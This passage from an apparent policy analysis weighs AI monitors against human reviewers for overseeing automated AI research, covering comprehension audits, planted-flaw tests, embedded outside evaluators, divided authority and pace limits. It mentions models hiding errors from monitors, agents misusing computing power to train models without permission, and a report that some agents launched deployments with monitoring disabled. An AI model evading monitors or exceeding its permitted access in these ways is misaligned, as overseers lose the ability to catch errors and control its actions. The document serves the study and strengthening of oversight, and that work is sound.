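If lost oversight is only a multiplier, an AI reviewer that catches as many dangerous errors as a person is an adequate replacement, and one that catches more is an improvement. Some of the strongest advocates of human oversight accept this in principle. Bodkin and colleagues would require human oversight until a company can present a strong safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe) for working without it. Clymer and colleagues would let AI systems assess safety evidence if there were a compelling reason to trust them. Both groups see people as the most reliable way to catch dangerous errors for now.

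Catching as much as a person does is a demanding standard for a monitor, though. The monitor has to do as well on errors that a model is trying to hide, and it must not miss the same errors as the other layers of review. Someone also has to check the monitor. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, warns that people may struggle to understand and verify a system in which AI oversees AI.

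Nobody can yet properly compare AI monitors with human reviewers. Apollo Research has tested AI monitors at both Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures in records of agents' work, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Without a measured catch rate for those people, a company can't show that its monitor is as good as a person.

If lost oversight is an independent source of catastrophe, even a perfect monitor may not be enough. If a chief executive tells AI agents to train a secret loyalty into the next model, a monitor that looks for unauthorised changes will not flag it, because the executive authorised the change. A human engineer given the same instructions might refuse or call a journalist, and a better monitor cannot replace that safeguard.

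The choice between AI and human reviewers can therefore depend on s. Suppose AI reviewers would raise the catch rate to 75% and leave s unchanged, while human reviewers would raise it to only 70% but halve s, because some of them could refuse to go along with a plot. Total risk would be lower with AI reviewers if s is zero (1.75% against 2.1%), but lower with human reviewers if s starts at 1% (2.6% against 2.75%).

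Human reviewers would halve s only if they were free to object. Reviewers who fear dismissal, or who see only what the chief executive chooses to show them, might leave it at 1%, and the company would then have a lower catch rate without any reduction in s. A monitor could also do more than this example assumes. If it sent its alerts to a regulator as well as to the chief executive, a plot would be harder to hide. Such a monitor would still do little against a gradual loss of human influence.

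### Helping people catch more errors

In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues proposed "comprehension audits", which are oral examinations for the people responsible for AI-written research. An auditor, ideally an outsider working inside the company, picks a piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and studies the code and records. The team then gets short notice of a meeting of about 90 minutes. Its members may use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions. Between them they must be able to explain the design, the code and the reasons for their decisions. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, which the whole industry has trouble doing.

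If the team fails an audit, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until someone understands it. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything. The audits should make reviewers more likely to recognise errors, partly because people check work more carefully when they expect to answer for it.

The audits are meant to detect a general loss of understanding. If staff would fail on a quarter of projects, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on one project in 20, the company would need 90 audits for the same chance. Random audits could easily miss a back door in a single project.

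Under the proposal, audits would grade teams, and companies could not punish individuals, because staff could otherwise take the blame for losing track of work that the company pushed them to delegate. Auditors who depend on the company for money or access have a reason to be lenient. Nobody has tried the audits yet, and the pilot that Bodkin and colleagues suggest would not oblige a company to stop anything.

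Pistillo and colleagues want to measure how well review works. In November 2026 they asked a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to write a standard for what companies disclose about the review and decisions they delegate to AI. Companies would plant flaws throughout their agents' work and report the share that gets past both the monitors and the human reviewers, which would be a direct estimate of the miss rate. American airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into security screeners' X-ray feeds. The companies' results would probably be too favourable, because people and models both behave differently when they suspect a test.

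Companies would also report how long people take to review and fix what the monitors flag, how much computing power agents can use without approval, and which decisions only people may make. To test whether those people use their own judgement, companies would give them deliberately bad proposals from AI agents and count how many they reject.

Disclosure doesn't lower risk by itself, but it lets regulators and company boards act on problems they otherwise wouldn't know about. No government has adopted the standard. California and New York passed AI safety laws in September and December 2025 that require companies to publish safety documents, but these mostly don't cover delegation. Anthropic publishes average figures for how much of its research AI leads, and on 16 November 2026 a California agency recommended requiring similar reports. Chan and colleagues, in the March paper, suggest that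 companies start with fairly easy-to-keep records of things like how researchers divide their time and what agents are allowed to do.

The four safeguards that Clymer and colleagues proposed in April 2025 are broader. Two should be in place by the time agents do most of a company's research:

- Staff thoroughly understand how the company trains and tests its models and how it knows they are safe.
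- The company can detect agents that misuse large amounts of computing power, for example to train a model without permission.

The other two should be in place by the time agents could improve themselves to catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with little human help:

- The company quickly tells its government about potentially catastrophic new risks.
- Its security is good enough to stop people or AI systems from stealing its models.

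The first two safeguards raise the catch rate, the third gives a government time to respond, and the fourth mainly reduces misuse. All four are non-binding recommendations, and companies have only partly met them. Anthropic admits that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand, which falls short of the first. Both leading companies monitor their agents, as the second recommends, but Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled. Clymer and colleagues warned that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, and about a year after that warning, AI was writing most of Anthropic's code.

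### Letting outsiders in

In the September paper, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report how far they have automated research, what limits the pace of progress, and how they oversee the systems they use internally. Independent auditors could also test those systems before companies use them, or work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear power stations.

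Companies have since adopted a voluntary version. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed the idea (CNBC, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*). On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Its four layers are technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor and an independent board committee (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its message to companies as "police yourselves".

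Anthropic chose Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. By mid-October Anthropic had also given METR employee-level access. A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* welcomed the move but objected that six people cannot audit a frontier lab.

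On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can see source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. But critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say this falls far short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal messages, and only two seem to have permission to talk to staff. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that the industry has no standards for such work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

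The companies and their evaluators have also disagreed about publication. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic says it now lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* explains that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo is allowed to say so.

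These restrictions matter more if s is above zero. An auditor can test whether monitors catch misbehaving models without meeting junior engineers, but an auditor looking for abuses by executives can't rely on witnesses those executives have approved. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assignments includes checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. They cover the models and the systems for testing and monitoring them, so the programme currently does more to raise the catch rate than to lower s.

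### Human approval and divided authority

In 2024 a group of international scientists, including Turing Award winners, proposed a red line under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". An executive who approved every training run without reviewing it would meet the approval requirement. The assistance requirement means people must take part in the work, which would rule out the fully automated research that OpenAI hopes to achieve.

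The red line is a statement by scientists and doesn't bind any company. Clymer and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful approval. A precise definition may not help much. In a survey of 25 AI researchers that Bodkin and colleagues cite, one respondent argued that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the risk that prompted it.

Who should give approval also depends on what the approval is for. To catch errors, a company needs someone who understands the work in detail, such as the engineer who knows the training code best. To check the people in charge, it needs someone whose job doesn't depend on them, such as an independent board member, who may be well placed to refuse an order to hide a faulty experiment even if they are poor at spotting one.

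Measures that divide authority target the second problem. In the earlier example, a plot that needs ten insiders has a 60% chance of meeting no objection. Changing the company's procedures so that the plot needed 20 insiders would lower that chance to 36%. Keeping the number at ten but adding one outside auditor with an even chance of noticing and speaking up would lower it to 30%. A single independent person with real access can provide more protection than ten extra employees and cost much less.

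The accord's board committees could play this role if their members are truly independent and learn about problems from someone other than the chief executive. Anthropic is considering which decisions to reserve for people, but reserving decisions for people would not divide authority if the same few executives made them all. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring governments' AI systems to obey the law, and giving citizens and civil society access to AI that can detect and document abuses.

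Staff also need to be able to speak up safely. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for violating its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill from June, includes whistleblower protections but has not become law.

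### Limits on the pace of automation

A slower pace would give reviewers more time. If agents produce 1,000 important changes a week and people can read 500, half go unread. Halving the pace would let people read every change, as long as the company did not cut its review staff.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require robust monitoring before a company expands automated research, limit how much capabilities may increase within a given period, or prepare ways to pause particular research jobs in data centres. Bodkin and colleagues describe proposals to cap the computing power that companies use for capabilities research and to require a delay before a new model may help with AI development. The delay would give people time to examine each model before it could influence its successor.

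Such limits would reduce s only if people used the extra time to stay involved. A company could obey a cap on computing power and still remove every person from the process. All these limits are still proposals. None of the accord's four layers restricts pace, although 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed an open statement in July 2026 calling for the industry to pace its development.

Chan and colleagues expect faster AI progress to bring medical cures forward by years or decades, so slowing it could also lead to more deaths. A limit that applied to only some companies would let the others take the lead, which might reduce safety if they were less careful. Governments would therefore need reliable ways to check that every company was complying.

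### What it costs to keep people in the process

As AI speeds up research, human review takes up a larger share of a project's time, and skipping it becomes more tempting. Suppose a project takes 80 hours of research and 20 hours of human review. Dropping the review would cut the total from 100 hours to 80, making the project 1.25 times as fast. If agents could do the research in eight hours, dropping the review would cut the total from 28 hours to eight, making the project 3.5 times as fast.

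When people simply follow their AI agent's advice, their review causes delay without adding independent judgement, so it doesn't improve safety. Reserving fewer decisions for people may help by giving them more time for each one. Ten reviewers who each work 40 hours a week have six minutes per decision if they must approve 4,000 a week, but ten hours if they must approve 40. The company then has to choose the right 40 and rely on AI monitors for the rest.

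Review can also draw effort away from alignment research. In the running example, halving the misalignment hazard cuts risk by one percentage point. If the same researchers reviewed agents' work instead, they would have to raise the catch rate by more than 14 points to cut risk as much. They might well manage that if supervision is poor, but would find it harder once the easy errors are gone. At a 90% catch rate, halving the misalignment hazard would cut risk by only 0.2 points. So whether another researcher should work on alignment or review depends partly on how good review already is.

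Oversight can itself concentrate power. Two bills introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 would grant emergency powers over AI, the FRONTIER Act to the commerce secretary and the AI Kill Switch Act to the homeland security secretary. A government that could stop a dangerous training run within minutes would be more likely to prevent harm. But Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow down every company except a favoured one. If lost oversight is only a multiplier, an emergency power mainly needs to be fast. If s is above zero, it also matters who can overrule the official who uses it.

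Tight security involves a similar conflict, because limiting who can access a model makes it harder to steal but leaves fewer witnesses if executives misuse it. Clymer and colleagues recommend very strong protection against theft, but acknowledge that the spread of AI could reduce the concentration of power. Admitting independent auditors to the secure area could provide some witnesses without releasing the model.

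### Choosing without knowing whether s is zero

In the earlier comparison, AI monitors were better if s was zero and human reviewers were better if it was 1%. A company that had to choose one should prefer the human reviewers only if it thought there was at least a 70% chance that s was 1%. But it could use both, with AI monitors reading everything and a smaller number of people keeping the decisions about training, release and the monitoring itself. If this raised the catch rate to 75% and halved s, the total risk would be 1.75% if s was zero, which is as low as with the monitors alone, and 2.25% if s started at 1%, which is lower than with either option alone.

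Other measures can be sorted in the same way:

| Measure | If lost oversight is only a multiplier | If it is also an independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Planted-flaw tests of monitors and people | Useful, because they measure the catch rate | Useful, especially if they also test whether people overrule bad proposals |
| Outside auditors who can talk to staff and publish | Useful as an extra layer of review | Useful as a check on the company's leaders |
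| Protection for whistleblowers | Useful, because staff can report missed errors | Useful, because staff can report abuses of power |
| Comprehension audits | Useful until AI review is demonstrably as good | Useful even after that, because they keep people able to object |
| Better alignment of models with their operators | Very useful | Reduces the hazards but leaves s |
| Replacing human reviewers with better AI monitors | Useful | May increase the total risk |
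| Keeping people in the process after AI has surpassed them at review | A cost with little benefit | Possibly the main safeguard |
| Emergency powers for one official | Useful if the official acts quickly and competently | May increase s |

The first three are the safest choices, because they help on either view and require giving up little compared with slowing down all research. Their value depends on how they are carried out, though. An auditor who may speak only to approved employees is a much weaker check on the company's leaders than assumed in the table.

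For the measures whose value depends on s, how easily a company could reverse its decision also matters. A company that keeps people involved and later learns that s is zero has lost some time and money, but it can hand over the work then. If it removes them and later learns that s is substantial, it may have nobody left who understands the research well enough to resume control, and its leaders may have little reason to want such people back.
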